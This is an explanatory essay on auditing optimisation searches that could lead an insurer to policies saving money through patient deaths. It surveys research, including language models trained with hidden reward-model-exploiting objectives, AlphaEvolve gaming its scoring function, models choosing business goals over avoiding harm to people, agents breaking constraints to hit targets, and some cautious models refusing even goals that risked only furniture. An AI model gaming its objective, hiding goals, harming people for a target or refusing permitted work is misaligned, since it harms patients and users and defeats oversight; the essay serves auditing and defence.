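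The way an analyst prepares the data can determine whether a search finds the harmful policy. Suppose the insurer fits a surrogate model only to members with five full years of records, which excludes everyone who died. The remaining members cost $115,000 each with the drug and $120,000 without it, so denial appears to cost $5,000 more and the search keeps the drug. If the analyst instead includes everyone and enters zero for the years after a death, denial appears to save $7,878. Both results can occur even if the data has no column that records deaths.

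Leaving patients who died out of the file protects patients here only because the drug costs less than the care it prevents. If the drug cost more, the search would arrive at a policy that denied it on price alone, and the file would not include the people who died as a result.

The same applies to a simulator. If it keeps death rates fixed under every policy, a search can't find policies that score better by causing deaths, but the simulator also can't show whether a policy would cause deaths in reality.

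### How many different policies the search tries

Selection can only spread a behaviour that some candidate already shows. If each candidate has a 1% chance of showing it, a population of 10 has about a 10% chance of including at least one that does. The chance rises to about 63% for a population of 100 and almost 100% for 1,000.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how behaviours spread when a language model learns by reinforcement. The training method, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that beat the group's average. With each batch of training, the push towards a behaviour is

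Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage in score, and κη is a constant for the training set-up. A behaviour seen in 10% of attempts gets ten times the push of an equally rewarding one seen in 1%, and a behaviour that never appears gets none. The team found that prevalence and advantage together predicted the changes during training more accurately than prevalence alone. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has a related aim, which is to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common.

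Simple harmful rules are the first thing for an auditor to look for, because random policies contain them far more often than complex ones. About half of all random policies refuse a given treatment, but a rule that harms people only when 20 separate settings each have a particular value would appear in about one in a million. A search could still build such a rule gradually, but only if the partial versions also improved the score.

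### Selecting among models that forecast one year ahead

Suppose the insurer has several models that predict each patient's costs for the coming year, with and without the drug, and it pays for the drug if that looks cheaper. The correct figures are $23,000 with the drug and $24,000 without it, so an insurer using an accurate model covers it. Deaths affect only later years' costs, so predicting the coming year's costs creates no incentive to favour them.

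One model wrongly predicts that an untreated patient will cost $22,500, so it denies the drug. Further training on one-year costs would correct the error. But if the insurer leaves the models unchanged for five years and then ranks them by the payouts for their own patients, this model's payouts are almost $7,900 lower per patient than an accurate model's, because its error leads to deaths. The insurer therefore selects it and bases its next models on it.

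If the insurer retrained its models every year, the error might disappear before any savings appeared. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the insurer retrains and compares its models, as well as what each model predicts.

### A firm that keeps its cheapest vendor

Customers' choices can serve as the outer loop in place of software. For example, an insurer might buy its approval system from competing vendors and renew the contract of whichever one cuts payouts most. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses one model of selection for both training loops and customers' choices, such as giving the next job to the AI agent that completed the last one. In that model, selection depends only on what agents do, so it can favour a behaviour regardless of the objectives the agents were built with.

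Their examples are AI agents, so applying the argument to an insurer's vendors is an inference. It seems sound if the vendors' systems deny different treatments, each vendor handles the same members for several years, and the insurer compares total payouts.

This would be a much weaker outer loop than population-based training. If five vendors each had an independent 10% chance of selling a system that denies the drug, the chance that at least one did would be about 41%. With three-year contracts, the insurer would choose a vendor only about three times in a decade. It would presumably also consider complaints, appeals and lawsuits, any of which could count against a vendor whose system denies an effective drug.

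Luck would also affect which gains a search finds. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) shows that a company that judges product tests by their raw estimated impact gives its teams a reason to run noisy tests. After one part of Amazon began adjusting the estimates for noise in 2024, teams ran fewer tests, and the ratio of real effects to noise more than doubled. An insurer that made the same adjustment would identify real savings more reliably, including any that came from deaths.

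A company that chooses between chat models by one metric can miss unwanted behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn "Love" reactions from users, each tested live on at least a million prompts. Moderate training increased the rate of these reactions by 9.7%, and aggressive training increased it by 28%. The researchers also read the responses and found that the aggressively trained model had begun to end conversations unnecessarily.

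The table shows which gains from harm each method can exploit, assuming its data or simulator includes the harm's effect on the score. The entries for Bayesian optimisation and vendors are inferences.

| Search method | Gain arrives within the period scored | Gain arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient training on one year's results | Yes | Normally no |
| Q-learning with no weight on the future | Yes | Sometimes, if its own habits confound its estimates |
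| Genetic algorithm in a simulator | Yes | No |
| Surrogate model fitted to past totals | Yes | No |
| Bayesian optimisation on live members | Yes | Sometimes, if later trials use the same members |
| Population-based training | Yes | Yes, if each learner keeps its own population |
| Choosing among vendors | Yes | Yes, if each vendor keeps the same members |

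## Checking the records a policy was inferred from, and reading the policy

After the search, the auditor still has to examine the policy and the records it was inferred from. The records show what happened under past decisions. A new policy changes some of those decisions, so a pattern that holds throughout the records may stop holding once someone acts on it.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

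In the mid-1990s, a project involving several American institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong.

One of the methods produced rules that people could read, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because asthmatic patients usually went straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the care that kept their death rate low.

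Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. A policy of sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% would send home all the asthmatic patients, and 250 of every 1,000 of them would die instead of 50. Checking the predictions against more records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records also had intensive care.

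This is a form of confounding. Asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and also led doctors to treat it more aggressively. The data held 46 facts about each patient but did not record intensive care, so a model could learn only the combined effect of the asthma and the extra treatment.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 chance of giving a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each fact about a patient a single weight. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, though nobody could inspect them to confirm this. They knew ways to correct that error, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but judged the networks too risky for real patients because there might be similar errors that nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant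 women also got unusually aggressive treatment, the networks might rate their risk too low. The team went ahead with logistic regression, whose weight for asthma they could change by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the patients with a model that is more flexible but still readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact and from a few pairs of facts:

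log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that a doctor can inspect, showing how the risk changes with a factor such as age or temperature. The asthma curve again showed a lower risk, as did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had missed the last two patterns, which may have the same explanation as the first. The model lost little or no accuracy by being readable. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, which the neural networks had beaten by only about 0.02 on these patients.

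A doctor can edit such a model by flattening the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Flattening it isn't enough, because an asthmatic patient would then look average even though the true risk at home is much higher. The right curve has to come from medical knowledge, since the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could bring the error back, because related facts in the data, probably including wheezing, would take over part of its effect.

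Whether the model needs editing depends on its use. In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for actuarial purposes and says it needs repair only before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer could therefore have a sound forecasting model and create a dangerous policy by using it to decide approvals. For every group that a policy treats as low-risk or low-cost, the auditor should find out what care the group has been getting and whether the policy would withdraw it.

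The auditor should also find out what blanks and zeros mean. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, apparently because staff entered 0 for any rate they considered normal. A zero in an insurer's payment file can mean good health, a move to a competitor or death. Missing events can be just as ambiguous. Caruana and colleagues modelled 30-day readmissions at a large hospital and found that old age barely raised the predicted risk. One reason they suggest is that some very elderly patients die at home.

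### Cost as a stand-in for need

Records can also mislead when the search learns to predict the wrong column. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The health systems wanted to find patients with the greatest medical need, but the algorithm predicted how much their care would cost in the future.

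The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed a problem. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the programme enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

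Reading the algorithm's list of inputs would not have revealed the bias either, because race was not on it. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a second measure of need, the number of chronic illnesses. They then worked with the developer to test a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

An auditor can make the same comparison wherever an objective uses money to represent health. The comparison is especially important when an insurer has already refused some people care. Their past costs are low because of the refusals, so a policy that treats low cost as low need would lead the insurer to refuse them again.

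### Estimating a new policy's results from old records

Insurers can rarely try a policy before choosing it, so they may rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's results from data gathered under an old one. The usual method gives more weight to records of decisions that the new policy would make often and the old one made rarely. If the old policy chose action a for patient x with probability μ(a|x), the new one would choose it with probability π(a|x), and the outcome was r, the estimate is

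V = (1/n) Σ [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] · r.

Suppose the insurer has one year of records for 1,000 members with the illness from the earlier example. Half had mild cases and half had severe ones. Doctors gave the drug to 20% of the members with mild cases and 80% of those with severe cases.

| Group | Members | Cost per member | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, with the drug | 100 | $13,000 | 5 |
| Mild, without it | 400 | $14,000 | 1.25 |
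| Severe, with the drug | 400 | $33,000 | 1.25 |
| Severe, without it | 100 | $34,000 | 5 |

In the records, members with the drug cost an average of $29,000 a year and those without it cost $18,000. Denying the drug appears to save $11,000 a year only because most of the untreated members had mild cases. To estimate the cost of denying everyone, the method counts each untreated severe case five times, because only one in five severe cases went untreated. The total is 400 × 1.25 × $14,000 + 100 × 5 × $34,000 = $24 million, or $24,000 per member. Giving everyone the drug comes to $23,000 per member by the same calculation, so the method correctly shows that denial costs $1,000 more per member in the first year.

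The correction works only if the file records severity. Otherwise, the analyst would see that half of all members got the drug, give every record a weight of 2, and get $18,000 and $29,000 again. The method would also fail if doctors had treated every severe case, because there would be no untreated severe cases to count.

Large weights also make the estimate less reliable. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each record's weight. For the 500 untreated members it is 1,000²/3,125 = 320, so their records give an estimate about as reliable as one from 320 equally weighted records. An auditor should ask for this number, because a file with millions of records may contain only a few that are relevant to the new policy.

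Even a perfect estimate covers only the outcome the analyst chose as r. If the insurer can find out which members are still alive, the auditor can keep the same weights and replace cost with survival.

### The dispute over the "AI Clinician"

The best-known medical argument about such estimates concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used 17,083 intensive-care admissions to learn a policy for giving fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Their AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 states and picks one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. Its objective was survival, so unlike the insurer's objective, it counted deaths directly.

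"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" tested its policy on records of 79,073 admissions from other hospitals and estimated that it would do better than the doctors had. Patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations also had the lowest death rate. This is weak evidence for the policy, because doctors often give unusual doses to patients who are unusually ill, sometimes for reasons the database doesn't record.

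In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including members of the AI Clinician's team, examined policies learned from similar data. They found policies that recommended minimal treatment for some of the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment looks harmful in the data, and there are hardly any records of minimal treatment to compare it with. This is the reverse of the error in the pneumonia data, where good treatment made a dangerous condition look safe.

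Long sequences of decisions are another difficulty. The records cover up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 decisions. If doctors happened to choose the recommended dose half the time, independently at each step, all 18 choices would match for only one patient in about 262,000. Real decisions aren't independent, so more patients match, but they are probably the ones whose treatment was simple. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) worked through the treatment the AI Clinician proposed for individual patients and questioned whether it learns optimal strategies at all.

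Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) answered part of this criticism in *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They defined four situations in which certain doses would be clearly hazardous and counted how often the AI Clinician and doctors chose them. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in three situations, and there was no significant difference in the fourth. The test is useful to auditors because it doesn't depend on estimating what would have happened under other treatment, though it doesn't show that the policy saves lives. Doctors could draw up a similar list of dangerous refusals for an insurer, and the auditor could test the policy against it in an afternoon.

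### How picking the best estimate picks its errors

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 candidate models and kept the one with the highest cautious lower bound on its estimated result. Like a search on a surrogate model, this also favours candidates whose estimates happen to be too high, and the more candidates there are, the larger the overestimates among the top-ranked ones.

Suppose the insurer scores 100 policies, none of which changes payouts. It scores each one on a separate group of 1,000 members, whose five-year payouts have a standard deviation of $100,000. The average for each group has a standard error of $100,000/√1,000, or about $3,160. The lowest of 100 such averages is typically about 2.5 standard errors below the true average, so the winning policy will appear to save about $7,900 per member, as much as denying the drug really saves. With 1,000 useless policies, the winner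 will appear to save about $10,200. The exaggeration is smaller when the policies are scored on the same members or differ only slightly, because their errors are correlated.

The remedy is to score the winner again on records that the search never used. On average, a useless policy's apparent saving will vanish. If the insurer can't produce this second score, the auditor should treat the reported saving as unproven. But fresh records from the same source have the same confounding, so the asthma rule would pass this test, and denying the drug would pass too because it does save money.

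### Removing one rule at a time

If the policy is a list of rules, the auditor can restore each refused treatment in turn and rescore the policy. The cheapest policy in the worked example refuses both the drug and the useless scan. Restoring the drug raises five-year payouts by $7,878, and restoring the scan raises them by $2,000. In a policy with hundreds of rules, the auditor can rank the refusals by these increases to decide which to show to a doctor first. Thompson investigated the evolved circuit in a similar way, by holding one cell at a time constant.

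This check can miss the effect of a rule that overlaps with another. Suppose the policy refuses the drug and also refuses visits to the only specialists who can prescribe it. Restoring the drug alone changes nothing, because nobody can get a prescription, so the refusal looks unimportant. The auditor can catch this by undoing rules in pairs. 100 rules make 4,950 pairs, so it is quicker to start with rules that affect the same patients.

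The auditor shouldn't rely on written descriptions of the rules. *RideSkill* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to evolve programs that assign passengers to shared taxis, and to write a card explaining what each basic program is for. When a search ends, the model compares the card with the program's measured behaviour and classifies the result as a match, a wrong card, or an objective that rewarded the wrong behaviour. The model rewrites a wrong card, and the search starts again with a new objective if the old one was wrong. This routine is sensible, but the model that wrote the program also checks it, and the paper doesn't report how often each result came up. An insurer should give the check to someone other than the program's writer.

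### Paired runs that differ in one input

Zhao and colleagues also used a stricter test to check whether their finished dispatch program responded to the objective that a taxi company gave it. They simulated the same hours of Manhattan demand twice with the same random seed, once with the objective and once without it. Everything else was identical, so any difference between the runs came from the objective.

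In one pair of runs, the objective was to favour long trips. The table shows averages over five test periods.

| Measure | Without the objective | With the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for pickup | 1.66 min | 3.37 min |
| Time in the vehicle | 5.33 min | 7.07 min |
| Detour for other passengers | 0.30 min | 1.75 min |
| Trips completed | 82% | 72% |

Rides became 1.74 minutes longer, as the company would have hoped, but detours accounted for 1.45 of those minutes. Passengers also waited twice as long, and fewer of them reached their destinations before the run ended. The program would have looked like a success to someone who saw only the longer rides. Zhao and colleagues found these problems in the paired runs because they recorded several outcomes that weren't part of the objective.

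An auditor can do the same with individual decisions by submitting the same claim twice with one detail changed. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used matched cases like this to check medical language models that they had deliberately biased. One model tended to choose a low dose if the patient was Asian. The researchers measured how often each model gave the biased answer with and without the detail. Comparing the two rates distinguishes a model with this bias from one that recommends low doses to everyone.

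For the insurer, the auditor can usefully change details such as the patient's age, the stage of the illness and the number of earlier claims. If approval depends on how long the patient is likely to live, the auditor has a strong reason to look further. The test finds only dependencies on details that someone thinks to change, so it can miss a policy that responds to a postcode or prescription history that reveals much the same information.

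### Policies inside neural networks

A neural network has no list of rules to read. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues came closest to a realistic test of auditing one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models favour this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using the training data, the model's internal activity and carefully chosen prompts. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not find it.

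AI agents have since attempted the same task. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single agent succeeded 13% of the time. It often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, which the models had learned not to admit. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, and the agent looked for signs of the hidden behaviour in the continuations. These figures are generous because each attempt allowed ten guesses, but they may also understate what is possible now, since the agent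 was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

Success depended heavily on how the developer trained the model. On the hardest group, it averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. A technique meant to make models more honest lowered success overall, to 22.3%. It led models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

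Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran the test most like an insurer's approval system. In *Pando*, they trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and then predicted others. It was right in 94% of cases when the rule used one fact but only 57% when it used four, where guessing would be right about half the time. This suggests that a flat refusal of one drug would be easy to spot from outside, but a refusal that depends on four facts about the patient could go unnoticed. Ten random cases is a very small sample, though, and an auditor who can submit thousands of chosen claims should do far better.

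Zhong and colleagues also varied whether the models explained themselves truthfully. The auditor's average accuracy rose from 73% to 82% with truthful explanations and fell from 75% to 73% with misleading ones, so the auditor would have done better to ignore the misleading ones. Among the tools for examining the model's internals, only those that measure how strongly each fact affects the decision helped consistently, adding about three to five percentage points when explanations were absent or misleading. The other tools mostly showed which facts the model had read, whether or not it used them.

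Results for internal tools still depend heavily on the test. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) ranked an internal feature matching the planted objective first in all six paired runs. But the ranking compared text that displayed the objective with text that didn't, so the search started with a strong hint. When Wang and colleagues had an agent audit 163 of their biased medical models, it found racial bias most easily and age bias least. It did best on models that mentioned the bias when reasoning step by step, which auditors can't count on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to turn a model's internal activity into sentences. Auditors would need to check these sentences against the model's decisions, just as they would the model's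 own explanations.

In all these experiments, researchers had planted a behaviour and knew what counted as finding it. The insurer's network may have learned only to refuse the drug, without any hidden objective, and a perfect audit of its internals would then find the rule "deny drug X".

### What a readable rule leaves out

That rule doesn't mention death, and it looks just like "deny the scan". The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Refusing an expensive drug is ordinary cost control, so a reader who doesn't know what the drug does has no reason to question it. Caruana and colleagues warn that even a fully readable model shows only correlations, and that people will be tempted to interpret these as causes.

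A rule can also cause harm indirectly. Suppose the policy never refuses the drug but requires patients to renew their approval every 30 days. Some patients will miss a renewal, and the sickest may be the most likely to. The rule looks like paperwork, but its savings could come from the same deaths that refusing the drug would cause.

The auditor can tell harmless savings from savings that depend on deaths by recalculating the savings from each rule that matters to the score with survival held fixed, as in the earlier breakdown of the paths from denial to payouts. Denying the scan still saves money in this calculation, but denying the drug no longer does. The calculation needs an estimate of how long patients live with and without the drug, which is in neither the rule nor the payout file.

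## Testing in simulation before the policy is used

A simulator can supply the missing estimate of how long patients live under each policy. It applies a policy to invented members year by year and records what they cost and what happens to them.

Each simulation run tests one policy, and the insurer may search again next year and get a different one. The auditor can therefore run a second search, with an objective that rewards harm, to see which harmful policies the insurer's search might find.

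### Searching for harm on purpose

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) audited language models by writing an "auditing objective" that gives a high score to any prompt and output showing a chosen fault, then searching for high-scoring pairs that the model really produces. Such a search looks only for the fault that its objective describes. To find cases where the model switched languages, for example, the objective added a score for how French the prompt was to a score for how English the output was. A search with another objective found hundreds of prompts that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write toxic statements about celebrities.

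An auditor checking the insurer could use the number of extra deaths as the search objective and consider only policies that lower payouts. The worked example with the drug, the scan and the check-up has eight possible policies. Five of them cost less than paying for everything, and four of those five refuse the drug, so the auditor would know before the insurer ran its search that minimising payouts would probably lead to a harmful policy. With hundreds of treatments, there are too many policies to list, so the auditor would need a genetic algorithm too.

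### Tax schemes and audit rules that evolve together

Tax authorities have a similar problem, because people who sell tax shelters change them whenever the rules change. After US auditors learned to detect a shelter called BOSS, a variant called Son of BOSS got past them. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes STEALTH, a program built to anticipate such changes by evolving a population of tax schemes and a population of audit rules against each other.

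Each scheme is a list of whole numbers, which a set of grammar rules turns into transactions. The model has five parties, numbered from 0, and the program picks one by dividing the next number in the list by five and taking the remainder. For example, 11 leaves a remainder of 1, which selects a partnership called NewCo, and 10 leaves 0, which selects a buyer called Mr Brown. Later numbers determine what each party hands over, such as a hotel in exchange for cash. The simulator then checks that the transaction is possible, applies a simplified version of US partnership tax law, and calculates the tax.

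An audit rule is a score sheet that gives points to suspicious events, and the points must add up to 1 because auditors have limited time. The program multiplies each event's points by the number of times it occurs and adds the results to get the audit score s, which stands for the likelihood of an audit. If a scheme creates a deductible loss of d, its fitness is

d(1 − s),

and the score sheet's fitness is the same number with a minus sign. Suppose a scheme creates a $100 loss using one event worth 0.4 points. Its fitness is 60. A scheme that creates the same loss without triggering anything on the sheet scores 100.

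Hemberg and colleagues tested the program on a known scheme called iBOB. In their version, Mr Jones controls a hotel through a chain of partnerships. His share is worth $198 and its basis, the cost that tax law subtracts from the sale price, is $119, so a sale would leave him with a taxable gain of $79. So a family trust he also controls first buys the stake in the partnership that owns the hotel, paying with a $198 promissory note it never intends to honour. A tax election lets the trust raise the basis to $198. The partnership then sells the hotel to Mr Brown with no taxable gain.

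They ran three experiments, each with 100 runs of 100 generations. In the first, no entry on the score sheet could detect iBOB. The early schemes used cruder tricks, the score sheets adapted to catch them, and iBOB then took over in the runs that found it. Only 34% of runs found it within 100 generations, so if a single run of such a search finds no scheme, that is weak evidence that none exists. In the second experiment, the score sheet had entries for iBOB and the other tricks, and no scheme did well.

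The third experiment forced the lowest of the four entries on each score sheet to zero, so auditors always ignored something. A scheme that used the ignored event spread quickly. Points on the score sheets then slowly shifted to that event, which left another event ignored for the next scheme to use. Hemberg and colleagues added the constraint to produce this cycle, so the result doesn't show that real tax evasion oscillates. But the cause is plausible, since auditors who can't watch everything must leave a gap that evaders can find.

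The first experiment most closely matches an insurer's situation. A regulator might monitor complaints, appeals and sudden changes in spending, but not deaths. A policy that annoyed members would attract attention, so a search that selected for avoiding scrutiny would drop it. Because patients who die can't complain and their deaths aren't monitored, a policy that saved money through early deaths could spread.

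In all 100 runs of a further test, STEALTH also found a version of iBOB with a longer chain of partnerships, and it never selected a similar-looking sequence that had no tax benefit. However, its designers had narrowed the grammar to help the search and had not yet compared its schemes with real tax returns.

### Rediscovering loopholes that regulators had closed

One way to test such a search is to give it an old rule and see whether it finds the loopholes that people later discovered. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, did this with SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. To build the 32 historical systems, the team took real regulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and kept those amendments as the answer key. Another 20 systems are synthetic,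 with planted loopholes, and the last 20 are those synthetic systems rewritten as fiction, with settings such as a magical academy.

The team used reinforcement learning to train an open language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, separately on each system. They gave the model the rules and the scoring scheme but not the simulator's workings, and told it to score well without mentioning loopholes. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote six strategies in plain language. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each strategy into actions, worked out their effects from a fixed description of the system, and calculated the score. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the program wrote a patch to close it and added the patch to the rules for the next round. A strategy that broke a patch received no reward. Other strategies received more reward for ranking higher among the six, plus a bonus for beating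 the best score so far.

Three other methods were also limited to 60 strategies but did not train the model. In repeated sampling, the model wrote every strategy from the original rules. In evolutionary prompting, it combined and altered the best strategies, as a genetic algorithm does. In iterative prompting, the prompt included the growing list of patches. The table gives the share of the answer key that each method rediscovered.

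| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Repeated sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules, where about 91% of the strategies it found matched a real amendment. It had no such lead on the planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues suggest that real regulations have several interacting weaknesses, so a search that keeps adapting does better on them, while a system with planted loopholes has little left to find after the first success. An auditor with a small budget could reasonably start with repeated sampling, which needs no training and came within eight points of reinforcement learning on the historical rules.

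The historical loopholes are public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them in its original training. That can't fully explain how it found loopholes, because every method used the same model and found at least half of the loopholes in the fictional worlds.

In one example, the system rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply, and the model generated a plan to book a longer, cheaper flight and get off at the connection. The plan included bringing only hand luggage, because checked bags go on to the final stop, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. It matched nine of the ten rule changes in the answer key.

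The plan also suggests why larger penalties had little effect. Liu and colleagues multiplied every penalty in the historical systems by factors from 0 to 20. At the highest factor, a 100-point penalty for losing an account in a social media system would become 2,000 points. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. The size of a penalty matters little to a strategy that avoids triggering it, so raising penalties alone may not repair an objective.

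Patching had a similar weakness. When the team extended training to 100 rounds on five systems, the model kept finding loopholes, including 64 in the rules on drug patents. Many patches banned a strategy's wording but not its mechanism, and later strategies often used the same mechanism in more compliant language. An insurer that responded to a bad audit by banning the phrase "deny drug X" could end up with a rule that delays the drug until it no longer helps.

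Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of real economic damage, because the simulator simplifies how people exploit rules and how institutions respond. The answer key also contains only loopholes that regulators noticed, and language models did much of the judging. People agreed with the matching judge in 93 of 100 cases and accepted 89.8% of the simulator's interpretations of which actions a strategy involved. Liu and colleagues propose using such searches to test new laws before they take effect, with experts checking every result. That seems the right use for an insurer too, since a simulated loophole gives a doctor something specific to check. A search that finds no loopholes doesn't show that the policy is safe.

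### Whether a search that can recognise harm is safer

A genetic algorithm has no way to represent the fact that refusing a drug kills people. A language model that proposes policies may well have learned this in training, so it could in principle reject a policy that a genetic algorithm would keep.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use this knowledge. It gave them management decisions in eleven fields, including healthcare and insurance. In each decision, one option met a business goal but harmed people, and the other was safe but missed the goal. A control set was the same except that the harm fell on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so the right choice was to pursue the goal. The table shows how often five of the models made the right choice in each set.

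| Model | Avoided harming people | Met the goal when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% |

When the researchers asked the models directly how harmful the options were, the models' answers agreed with people's. The models that chose harmful options therefore gave the goal priority over avoiding harm they could identify. Some of the cautious models seem to have avoided anything described as damage, even to furniture. Adding a sentence that stressed the goal's importance lowered some models' safety scores by more than ten points.

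These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose differently. *ManagerBench* also forced a choice between two options, whereas a real manager could look for a third. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave models more freedom. In its 40 scenarios, they worked towards a performance target on a simulated computer system. Depending on the model, they broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0% to 62.8% of cases, and newer versions were not always better. Many models later rated their own actions as unethical.

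The scenarios in *ManagerBench* state the harm explicitly, which makes it easy to recognise. In SocioHack, the model had to identify what was wrong with a strategy without being told, and when Liu and colleagues asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them. It did well when a strategy raised an obvious legal or ethical issue, and badly when the problem lay in an ambiguous procedure or in how two rules interacted. It often refused when asked outright to find and exploit a loophole, but almost never when asked to maximise a score under the same rules.

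The ability to recognise harm is useful, but it does not protect patients if the same model is also being used to lower payouts. The insurer would do better to give a separate model the policy and some medical background, ask it who could be hurt, and send the answer to a doctor. "Deny drug X" is an easy case for such a reviewer, provided that it has information about what the drug does. A rule that makes patients renew their approval every 30 days would probably be harder, because it is much closer to the procedural loopholes that the SocioHack model missed.

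### Checks inside the search

If an auditor examines only the winning policy, the whole population may already share its fault. In the worked example, the proportion of policies refusing the drug doubled in one generation. Catching a bad candidate before it produces offspring takes less work, and fixing the objective before the search starts takes even less.

Google DeepMind added a check of the second kind to AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and evolution keeps the best ones. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. The system can't edit the function that scores its programs, but it still found ways to exploit that function. In one case it created a new kind of list and redefined its "length".

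Before a search begins, a critique agent reads the problem and the scoring function and looks for weaknesses that have led to such tricks before. The mathematicians can also run a quick test on their own computer and look at a picture of the result. Bäuerle and colleagues found the agent good at catching common problems, but new tricks still appeared often during the searches. One mathematician said that when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". The users learned to start with short runs, check the results, correct the scoring function and start again. They mostly checked the mathematical objects and pictures, because the programs could be more than a thousand lines long. An insurer could similarly look at what happens to a few simulated patients, which a doctor can judge without reading the policy.

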